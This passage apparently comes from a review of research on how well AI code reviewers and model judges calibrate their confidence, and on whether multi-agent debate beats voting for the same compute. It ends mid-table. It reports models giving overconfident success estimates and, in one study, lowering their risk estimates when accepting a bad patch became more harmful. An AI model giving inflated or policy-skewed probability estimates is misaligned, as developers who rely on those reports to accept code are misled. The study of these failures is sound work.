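Platt scaling rescales a reviewer's estimates with two constants, $a$ and $b$, which the developer fits to past estimates whose outcomes are known. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, write the method in terms of log-odds. In terms of ordinary odds, it turns an estimate $p$ into a new estimate $p'$ like this:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

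If $a$ is 1 and $e^b$ is one fifth, the formula divides the odds by five. An estimate of 73 per cent becomes 35 per cent, 90 per cent becomes 64 per cent, and 50 per cent becomes 17 per cent. A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 also pulls the estimates closer together. Any $a$ above zero keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. For GPT, then, a calculation that costs almost nothing improved calibration more than a review at more than twice the price. The researchers do not say whether they tested the rescaling on patches they had not used to fit it. If they used the same patches for both, 0.01 is too low, but the gap is so large that rescaling would probably still beat the bug-finding review.

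The ordinary reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so a well-fitted curve would probably move most of the estimates close to 35 per cent. They would then be well calibrated but contain little information about any particular patch. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* proves that a form of ECE for multi-step work cannot detect this lack of information. It also describes a test on customer-service tasks in which Platt scaling changed AUROC by about 0.3 standard errors but changed a score that rewards accurate probabilities by about 43 standard errors.

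The past estimates used for fitting must resemble the new work. Afrin and Shihab prove that labelled cases (those with known outcomes) from one task, together with unlabelled cases from another, cannot guarantee calibration on the second task. For any method, there are two possible versions of the second task that look identical without labels, and the method's calibration error will be at least 25 points on one of them.

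They also measured the problem in practice, mostly with small models that judged answers in eight areas, from school mathematics to summarising. Platt scaling made the estimates worse in 34 per cent of transfers from one area to another. A simpler method, temperature scaling, made them worse in only 9 per cent when they fitted it to 16 labelled answers from the new area. Temperature scaling leaves out $b$, so it can move an estimate towards 50 per cent but never past it. It could not have corrected GPT's reviewers, because only 35 per cent of the patches worked and an estimate of 73 per cent would have stayed above 50 per cent.

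### Agreement and reviewers from another family

Several models can all be overconfident about the same task. Kaddour and colleagues counted each estimate made before the work as a prediction of success if it was above 50 per cent and of failure if it was below. The three models made the same prediction on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. After the bug-finding reviews, the models agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were right.

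The 13 per cent figure is lower than any of the three success rates, possibly because a shared prediction counted as right only when it held for all three models' patches. The improvement to 38 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the later reviewers had both the patches and a new instruction. Reviewers that predicted failure more often could also have been right more often simply because failure was the more likely outcome on these tasks. Still, the figures are a clear warning that agreement among three optimistic models is poor evidence of success. The models never exchanged messages, so the results don't show whether agents become too confident after discussing a question.

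Reviewers might also be overconfident because they favour work from their own model. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. On average, GPT estimated a 74 per cent chance that its own patches were correct and 51 per cent for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72 per cent for its own patches and 91 per cent for GPT's. All four combinations were overconfident, so favouring their own work can't be the main reason reviewers' estimates are high. GPT's lower estimates for Gemini's patches were no more useful for ranking them, with an AUROC of 0.39, though 25 tasks are too few to establish that GPT did worse than chance.

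### How a constant estimate would have scored

Most patches in this experiment failed, so any change that lowered the estimates was likely to improve calibration. The next table compares the reviewers' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two imaginary reviewers that never read the patch. One always gives 0 per cent, and the other always gives the model's true success rate. Their scores follow directly from the success rates.

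| Brier score | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Bug-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Always 0 per cent | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Always the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Being pessimistic about every patch gives more accurate probabilities than the ordinary review for every model, and roughly matches the bug-finding review for Claude. Using the true success rate, a single number from past records, as the estimate for every patch is more accurate than any of the real reviewers. On tasks where 80 or 90 per cent of patches work, the bug-finding instruction could make a reviewer underconfident.

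The small sample limits the conclusions about discrimination more than those about overconfidence. The gap between estimates and outcomes was 34 points or more, which is too large to be explained by having only 100 tasks. But AUROC compares successes with failures, and each model had only 22 to 35 successes, which is too few to establish which of the three kinds of estimate ranks patches best.

### Models as judges

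Developers use models to judge other models' answers, and reviewing a patch is one example. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, all since superseded, on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model picked the answer it judged better and stated its confidence.

GPT-4o was right on 50 per cent of the pairs, no better than chance, but its confidence estimates clustered between 90 and 100 per cent and its ECE was 39 points. GPT-4.1 was right on 63 per cent, with an ECE of 26 points. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77 per cent, with an ECE of 12 points. More accurate judges were generally less overconfident, perhaps because confidence near 100 per cent exceeds accuracy by less when more verdicts are right. The researchers also asked each judge ten times and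 used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. This raised GPT-4o's ECE to 47 points, which suggests that it often repeated the same wrong verdict.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, and two models had better Brier scores than the human who took the test. But some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The models were rating their own answers, which may be a different skill from judging another agent's.

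### Later models

A much stronger model was still overconfident before attempting problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87. The model estimated its chance of success at 62 per cent on average, but it solved 10 per cent of the 87, with proofs that a computer program checked.

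Its ranking was more informative than those in the coding experiment, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems for which its estimate was at least 75 per cent, but only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. The estimates could still help a mathematician choose where to start, as long as the mathematician doesn't treat them as probabilities.

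*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports errors in the same direction for GPT-5.1 agents on five other benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 under every method tested. The two closest follow-ups on code review use newer models but change the task, so neither is an exact replication.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a web framework. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and they returned a verdict without a probability. The researchers chose difficult cases. All but a few of the 55 wrong patches had passed the benchmark's usual tests and failed only stricter ones. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

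| | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 47% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% |

A reviewer can catch more wrong patches by getting better at telling them from right ones, or just by rejecting more patches overall. From low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches without rejecting any more right ones, so it had become better at telling them apart. Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more of the 35 right ones. The average of its success rates on the two groups stayed at 58 per cent, so it had mostly become stricter. At high effort, Haiku caught more wrong patches and rejected fewer right ones than at medium effort.

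An approval from Opus at medium effort roughly doubles the odds that a patch is right. If 83 per cent of incoming patches are right, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django patches that pass the usual tests, 91 per cent of the approved ones will be right. If only half of incoming patches are right, 67 per cent of the approved ones will be.

The stricter tests may have made the reviewers look worse than they are. A model compared the tests with the original bug reports. It judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32. Some of the accepted patches may therefore have been good enough for the person who reported the bug.

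In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities. For each of 360 software issues, they took one patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed, so half of the 720 patches were bad and pessimism gave no advantage. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3 and Mistral-medium-3.5 estimated each patch's chance of failure without being able to run code.

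A reviewer that always estimated the risk at 50 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.25 on these patches. After the researchers rescaled the estimates using separate issues, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok scored between 0.24 and 0.25, and GPT-5.5 did better, at 0.22. GPT-5.5 gave the failing patch the higher risk in 73.5 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with about 55 per cent for DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5.5's estimates clearly contained some information about which patch was bad. The 73.5 per cent isn't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, because both patches in each pair came from the same issue and another model wrote them.

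The experiment also showed a problem with asking for a probability and a decision together. If accepting a bad patch does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a reviewer should reject any patch with a failure risk above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The relative harm should change that threshold but not the estimated risk. Yet when Kudum and colleagues changed only the harms and the threshold in the instructions, the estimates moved by 14 to 17 points on average. This was clearly more than the variation between repeated requests for three of the four models, but not for DeepSeek. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral on average gave lower risks when accepting a bad patch became more harmful, which is the more dangerous direction. Mistral sometimes repeated the threshold as its estimate.

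Under the high-penalty instructions, all four models did worse than if they had rejected every patch. A developer can avoid part of this problem by asking the model for the risk without mentioning penalties, then applying the threshold in ordinary code. In this experiment, that approach rejected every patch at the ten-to-one penalty, because no reviewer could identify a patch safe enough to accept.

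## Does debate or peer review beat asking one model several times?

A developer who can't trust one reviewer's estimate could instead pay for more answers, through a debate, a peer review or a vote over many answers from one model. Early papers reported that debate made models more accurate. In most later experiments, a vote or a longer attempt by one model did about as well for the same cost or less, though at least one careful study found otherwise.

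### How a debate runs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) expresses the debate rounds as a formula. Each of $N$ agents first answers the question $x$ alone, and agent $i$'s first answer is $y_{i,0}$. The agents then revise their answers simultaneously in each of $T$ discussion rounds, and a vote on their final answers decides the result.

In symbols, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose answers agent $i$ reads (including its own), $\mathcal{D}$ is one update by the model, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vote:

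$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\bigl(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\bigr), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$$

When $T$ is zero, the agents never read each other's answers, and the procedure is ordinary self-consistency. Researchers can therefore measure what discussion contributes by comparing a vote taken before it with a vote taken after it.

In 2023, Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer worked out step by step and with a model that reflected on its own answer. Debate beat both on six tasks that tested reasoning, factual accuracy and choosing chess moves. The debated answers were also less likely to include false claims that the model was uncertain about. But both alternatives use much less computation than a debate.

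### The price of a fair comparison

Three agents that each answer once and then discuss for two rounds write nine answers in total. If their result is compared with a single answer, any gain from having more attempts is wrongly attributed to discussion, and that gain can be large. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of five samples would be right 68 per cent of the time, a vote of nine 73 per cent, and a vote of fifteen 79 per cent. Real samples from one model share many errors, so the actual gain is smaller.

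Choi and colleagues prove that a vote over enough samples will almost always choose the right answer if that is the model's most likely answer. With more than two options, that answer's probability can be well below 50 per cent. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, extra samples make the vote more likely to choose it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as one debate:

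$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

Here $K$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of rounds, counting the first answers as a round. The term $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample (prompt plus answer). If prompts and answers are equally long, $r$ is one half.

A debate among three agents over three rounds takes nine model calls, which cost as much as nine samples. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the other two agents' answers from the previous round. That adds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 answers to read, each costing half as much as a sample, so the debate costs as much as 9 + 6 = 15 samples. The same debate with five agents costs as much as 35. If the three agents read all the answers from every earlier round, including their own, their total rises to 22.5.

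Shorter prompts can raise the figure further. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) measured debates with three agents and three rounds, in which the agents reread a growing transcript. These debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as nine independent samples, enough for about 31 samples.

When debate and a single-model method use different amounts of compute, the conclusion depends on which used more. A researcher can credit discussion with a gain only if the debate beats a single-model method that had at least as much compute. If a vote among one model's answers does as well as the debate with less compute, the researcher can conclude that discussion added nothing, even though the amounts weren't matched.

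### Votes against debates

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, both small models that newer ones have overtaken. The questions came from seven tests on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They compared each debate with a vote that counted the agents' answers before any discussion, so the vote always took less computation.

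| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds of discussion | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Across both models, a single answer scored 0.670, the vote 0.747 and the two-round debate 0.715. Debate scored more than 4 points higher than a single answer but about 3 points lower than the vote, and more discussion made the results worse.

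The results varied by test, however. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote scored 99 per cent and its two-round debate 76 per cent. On the other six tests, Qwen's debate and vote scored about the same, at 73.4 and 73.2 per cent. Llama's debate was still 2.5 points behind its vote on those six. Both models did worst when a central agent combined the answers in each round. After two rounds, this method averaged 65.5 per cent for Qwen and 60.9 per cent for Llama, lower than a single answer.

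Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the weak effect of discussion. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. In each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads. Suppose it reads five answers from agents that are also right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its counts become six and four, and its chance of being right stays at 60 per cent. If it reads four right answers, its chance rises to 70 per cent, and if it reads only two, it falls to 50 per cent.

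A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, discussion changes individual agents' answers but not their expected accuracy.

The final vote can still become less accurate, because voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. In the two-answer example, if five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, although no agent has become less accurate. Copying can also make a group too confident in a wrong answer.

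The proof assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by changing the procedure so that correct answers had more influence than wrong ones. Ferreira and colleagues also found that agents in ordinary debates changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Discussion can therefore correct errors, but it beats a vote only if it corrects more of them with the same amount of compute.

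Debate did not beat asking one model several times in an experiment on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 100 questions from each of several tests. Three copies of the model debated over three rounds, and the alternative was a vote among nine samples from the model, so both methods used nine answers per question.

| Average over 23 models | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
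|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The only statistically significant difference was on CommonSenseQA, where voting beat debate. The debates took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all their benefit came from the first exchange of answers. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after one exchange and then stayed about the same through the fifth round.

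Ferreira and colleagues first measured a loss of 1.8 points for debate. The loss disappeared after they found that long transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows without warning, so agents couldn't see part of the discussion. The same fault could have made debate look worse in other experiments.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether the content of the discussion matters. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, over three rounds. In a placebo version, the agents saw messages about unrelated questions instead of each other's messages. The real debate scored 56.7 per cent and the placebo 55.0 per cent, while a single answer scored 40.8 per cent. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from something other than what the agents told each other, such as extra attempts and the final vote.

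A vote of 16 samples scored 58.1 per cent on the same questions and used about 14,000 tokens per question, compared with nearly 20,000 for the debate. At equal tokens, voting scored an estimated 1.5 points higher than debate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate. Debate could therefore have helped this small model more than voting, but probably not by much.

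### Nine studies compared

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. In the studies that compared teams with both a single answer and repeated samples, 123 results favoured the team over a single answer, but in 53 of these the team did not beat repeated samples. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

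Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single model given repeated samples or a matched budget, and they tied or lost in 74 per cent of comparisons. The gap was 5.1 points against repeated samples and 1.2 points where researchers held a resource equal, such as thinking tokens or the number of steps. Only two studies made this stricter comparison, and one of them looked at agents that use tools.

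These averages describe the chosen studies and may not match the usual effect of using a team. Six of the nine studies set out to examine claims about teams sceptically, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Still, the average was negative in eight of the nine.

### Equal amounts of thinking

A model can also use a larger token budget for one long attempt instead of a vote. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and teams the same number of thinking tokens, meaning those used for intermediate reasoning, not for prompts or final answers. The single model could use them all in one attempt, while the team had to divide them among its agents. The questions required several linked facts, so an error in one step could make later steps wrong.

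They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all since superseded. Besides debate, they tried a sequential team, in which a planner divides the question into steps, workers complete them in order, and a final agent combines the results.

| Average accuracy | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 29.0% | 39.0% |
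| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

With only 100 thinking tokens, neither the single model nor the teams had room for useful reasoning. The teams did better, possibly because they did some work in their messages that did not count as thinking. Tran and Kiela report that at every larger budget, the single model was either the best or statistically tied with the best. The results were often close to a tie. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that teams trailed by an average of only 0.7 points across all the budgets in this study.

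Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one test, where it scored 60.0 per cent alone and 66.0 per cent in a debate, both with a limit of 500 tokens. The debate may still have used more reasoning. Tran and Kiela noticed that a single call to Gemini produced much less visible reasoning than the limit allowed, while a team's several calls produced more.

### Where teams came out ahead

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, an older model not specially trained to reason, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They varied the number of samples, agents and rounds, using up to about 20 times the compute needed for one answer.

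They also tested a layered method called mixture-of-agents. Several copies of the model answer the question, then each copy in the next layer reads all those answers and writes an improved one. After one or more of these layers, a final agent combines the last set of answers into one. Unlike agents in a debate, the copies don't keep the whole earlier conversation.

| Best setting of each method | Accuracy |
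|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
| Vote of ten samples | 68.7% |
| Debate, four agents and two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents, five copies and four layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting for budgets up to three times that of a single answer, and mixture-of-agents for larger budgets, ideally with one more copy than layers.

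Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points over voting could easily be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points is somewhat stronger evidence, and similar patterns appeared on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. The researchers chose the best setting of each method on the same questions they used to report its score. This probably helped the team methods more, because each had two numbers to adjust. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 team designs that were no better than the alternative. Choosing and judging a design on the same questions produced a false win 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent when the chosen design was judged on fresh questions.

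In the same experiment, no method raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama above 53 per cent, even when the method used more computation than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 64.3 per cent. Running a better model may therefore be a better use of computation than having weaker ones debate.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differed in which resources they kept equal between debate and the single model, and in how the single model used them. Each figure in the table is debate's accuracy minus the single-model method's accuracy.

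| Study | What was held equal | Single-model method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Number of first answers | Vote of five | −3.1 points |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Number of answers written | Vote of nine | −0.4 points |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | All tokens read and written | Vote | −1.5 points |
| Tran and Kiela, 500-token budget | Thinking tokens | One long attempt | −1.0 point |
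| Wunderlich and colleagues | Roughly equal estimated run time | Vote of ten | +1.3 points |

Debate compares better when the measure is run time rather than total tokens. A model can process a prompt's tokens together but must write its answer one token at a time, so reading another agent's answer takes much less time than writing one. If prompts and answers were equally long, the best debate in Wunderlich and colleagues' test would use as many tokens as 14 samples, not ten. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted only the tokens that models wrote, debate went from 1.5 points behind to 0.2 ahead, effectively a tie.

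How compute is measured can't explain every difference. Wunderlich and colleagues' vote had already stopped improving at ten samples, so four more would probably not have closed the gap. Model size may also matter. Mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points behind voting with Llama 3.1-8B in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, but ahead with the 70-billion-parameter model. A small model may find it too difficult to combine conflicting answers into a better one, which voting doesn't require. The two experiments used different settings, so this explanation remains untested.

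### Talking about the same evidence

Some limits on discussion follow from information theory. Suppose every agent receives the same question and documents, $X$, and has no outside source of information. Anything an agent writes then depends only on $X$, earlier messages and random choices that have nothing to do with the right answer, $Y$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the whole transcript, $H$, therefore adds no information about the answer:

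$$I(Y; H \mid X) = 0$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reader who had already studied $X$ would gain nothing from the debate. Tran and Kiela make a related point about agents that receive only a summary of $X$. The summary can leave out evidence but can't add any, so an ideal reader does at least as well with the original.

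Real models are not ideal readers, so a message from one agent may prevent an error by supplying a calculation that another agent failed to make. The same model could also have made that calculation in another sample or a longer attempt, so the theorem doesn't settle whether debate or voting is the better use of a limited budget. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become more competitive when a context is so long or cluttered that a single model overlooks relevant parts.

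Discussion can add information when agents begin with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose among four candidates, each rated on ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each agent also saw two of the other six, and all ten criteria together favoured the right candidate.

When the evidence was divided among Llama 3.1-8B agents, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time after debating and 7.7 per cent of the time when they voted without discussion. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The agents mentioned all of their private evidence on only 6 per cent of the questions, so the team rarely had the information it needed to reject the wrong candidate. One copy of the same model, given all the evidence, scored 92.5 per cent with a single answer and used about one thirtieth of the tokens.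 If the evidence fits in one model's context window, dividing it among agents can lower accuracy, and discussion may not make up the loss.

### When another round lowers accuracy

Discussion can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one (the repair rate), and $b$ the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one (the damage rate). If accuracy before the round is $p$, the expected change is

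$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

Accuracy falls when $p$ is above the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With a repair rate of 0.3 and a damage rate of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If agents start with 60 right answers out of 100, a round repairs 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, which leaves 66 right. If they start with 90, a round repairs 3 and spoils 9, which leaves 84. Repeated rounds move accuracy towards 75 per cent from either side, so a method that helps a weak model can harm a strong one, even if its repair rate is three times its damage rate.

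Sajjadi Mohammadabadi assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round and don't depend on how many other agents are right. Real rates probably vary, since an agent is more likely to change its answer when all the others disagree with it. A developer should therefore measure the rates on their own task and include a control in which agents answer again without reading anything from the other agents, because some answers change by chance.

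An external check can raise the threshold by blocking harmful changes. If the check accepts 90 per cent of repairs but only 10 per cent of harmful changes, the effective rates of repair and harm become 0.27 and 0.01, and the threshold rises to about 96 per cent. To show that discussion itself is useful, a researcher must also let the single model use the same check.

### Peer review with separate roles

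*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces open debate with something close to a proposer-checker-reviewer team. An author agent answers the question and shows its reasoning. Several reviewers, who can't see each other's comments, each accept or reject the answer and give a confidence score and reasons. A rejection must identify an error. A meta-reviewer reads the reviews and makes the final decision. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author agent one set of suggestions for a revision. The cycle can repeat, but the tests allowed only one revision.

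In one school mathematics problem, the first of four dogs weighed 10 pounds. The author correctly calculated that the last dog weighed 22 times as much, but then set the last dog's weight to 10 pounds and gave that as the answer. One reviewer pointed out that this contradicted the weight given for the first dog, while another rejected the answer without a useful explanation. The meta-reviewer called for a new calculation, and the author then gave the correct answer, 220 pounds.

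Because models often overstate their confidence, Wang and colleagues adjusted each reviewer's score using the average probability of the tokens in its review:

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P(t_k)\right)$$

Here $P(t_k)$ is the probability the model gave to the $k$th of $N$ tokens. The result measures how predictable the wording was to the model. A reviewer could write a wrong objection in predictable language, so the result may be a poor guide to whether the reviewer's verdict is right.

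MARS reduces reading mainly by having reviewers work separately. In a debate where every agent reads all the others, the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, while in MARS it grows in proportion to the number of reviewers. The table shows results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, for GPT-4o-mini, which has since been superseded.

| GPT-4o-mini on GPQA | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
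|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.3% | 677 |
| Self-consistency | 40.7% | 2,910 |
| Debate | 47.5% | 17,083 |
| MARS | 48.3% | 7,903 |

Wang and colleagues tested five older models on GPQA, MMLU and GSM8K. MARS scored higher than debate in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a small margin, and used roughly half as many tokens. The saving in tokens is much clearer than any gain in accuracy, because each result averages three runs of 100 questions and most individual differences in score could be due to chance.

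MARS also beat self-consistency in 14 of the 15 combinations, by about 2 points on average, but used more tokens. On GPQA with GPT-4o-mini, MARS used about as many tokens as 12 single answers, while self-consistency in the table used about as many as four. Voting over more answers might have matched MARS, although the smaller vote scored below a single answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether peer review beats voting when both use the same number of tokens.

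When Wang and colleagues gave MARS reviewers personalities such as "conservative" or "aggressive", which changed their style but gave them no new evidence, accuracy on GPQA fell for all five models. Aggressive reviewers often raised needless objections to correct answers, which could lead the meta-reviewer to request a harmful revision. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar drop in debates, where eccentric personalities lowered average accuracy from 84.4 to 81.9 per cent.

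### Debate before a judge

Researchers also use debate to help a judge who can't easily check an answer alone. Typically, two agents argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Because the aim is to improve the judge's decision, the debate should be compared with the same judge working alone or with one adviser. A vote among the debaters wouldn't show whether the debate helped the judge.

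Khan et al. and Kenton et al. studied this arrangement in 2024. Ferreira et al. summarise this line of work as showing that debate's benefits are clearest when one side has information the other lacks. This fits the information argument, because a debater who has read a document can tell the judge something new by quoting it. If the judge has already read the document, the quote adds no new evidence, though the debate may still draw attention to a passage the judge overlooked.

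Similarly, a checker that has read the whole repository can report evidence that a reviewer with only the patch doesn't have, such as a later function that discards the new data. If the reviewer could read the repository too, a developer should compare the two-agent team with a single reviewer that reads it directly, given the same total budget.

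## Does discussion make a group of models too sure of itself?

Debate can change how many agents agree and how much confidence they report without changing their accuracy. Agreement is good evidence for an answer when the agents worked separately, but it is weaker evidence after a discussion because some agents may have adopted the answer only because others gave it.

### How agents count the same evidence twice

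Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, on yes-or-no questions where either answer is equally likely. If a second agent is equally accurate, makes independent mistakes and gives the same answer, the odds that the answer is right multiply to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A third such agent raises them to 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. But if the second and third agents copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. Someone who sees only three matching answers can't tell which case applies.

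In a debate, the agents first answer separately. Once they have read each other's answers, an unsure agent may switch to the most common one. In the next round, the others see one more vote for that answer, though no agent has found a new reason for it. An agent can even count its own argument as confirmation when an agent it persuaded repeats it.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,300 team attempts at tasks ranging from medical questions to programming. The teams had three, five or seven agents running open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and most could discuss for up to five rounds. When a team agreed in the first round, before its agents had read each other's answers, it was right 82 per cent of the time. Teams that needed more rounds were right 46 per cent of the time, whether or not they eventually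 agreed. Agents tend to agree at once on easy questions, so discussion didn't cause all of this difference. Even so, a developer who records only that a team agreed, and not when, loses useful information about how likely its answer is to be right.

The first-round majority usually won. A correct majority kept its answer in about nine tenths of cases, and a wrong majority did so in about two thirds. A correct minority was less likely to prevail in a larger team. With three agents, it prevailed in 7.9 per cent of discussions and lost in 11.4 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent and 17.7 per cent with seven agents.

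Pitre and colleagues also had language models label what went wrong in 3,211 failed discussions. The models labelled 33 per cent as cases where agents had agreed because others did, or had treated consensus itself as evidence. Premature agreement of any kind appeared in 60 per cent. In a comparison without the coding tasks, it appeared in 71 per cent of failed discussions and 20 per cent of successful ones.

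That contrast is less reliable than it looks, because the instructions for labelling failed discussions assumed a failure, while those for successful ones left out the outcome. In a separate set of 304 discussions, half of them successful, the labelling model never saw the outcome. It found premature agreement in 134, split almost evenly between discussions that ended in right and wrong answers, so agents may often agree too early and still be right.

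### Ten agents with and without discussion

Measuring the effect of reading other agents' answers requires a comparison group that revises its answers without reading them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) built teams without roles, each made of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B, with 7 to 8 billion parameters). The teams answered questions from GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into school mathematics problems, and from MMLU-Hard, the paper's name for a set of five difficult MMLU subjects that includes college physics and formal logic.

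Each agent gave an answer, a short explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 100. It then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

- In the debate, it saw the other nine agents' answers, confidence scores and shortened explanations, with a warning that they might be wrong.
- In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In a second control, it saw explanations of unrelated problems.

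The team's most common answer won in all three conditions, so the debate's only advantage was relevant information from other agents.

| Accuracy | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
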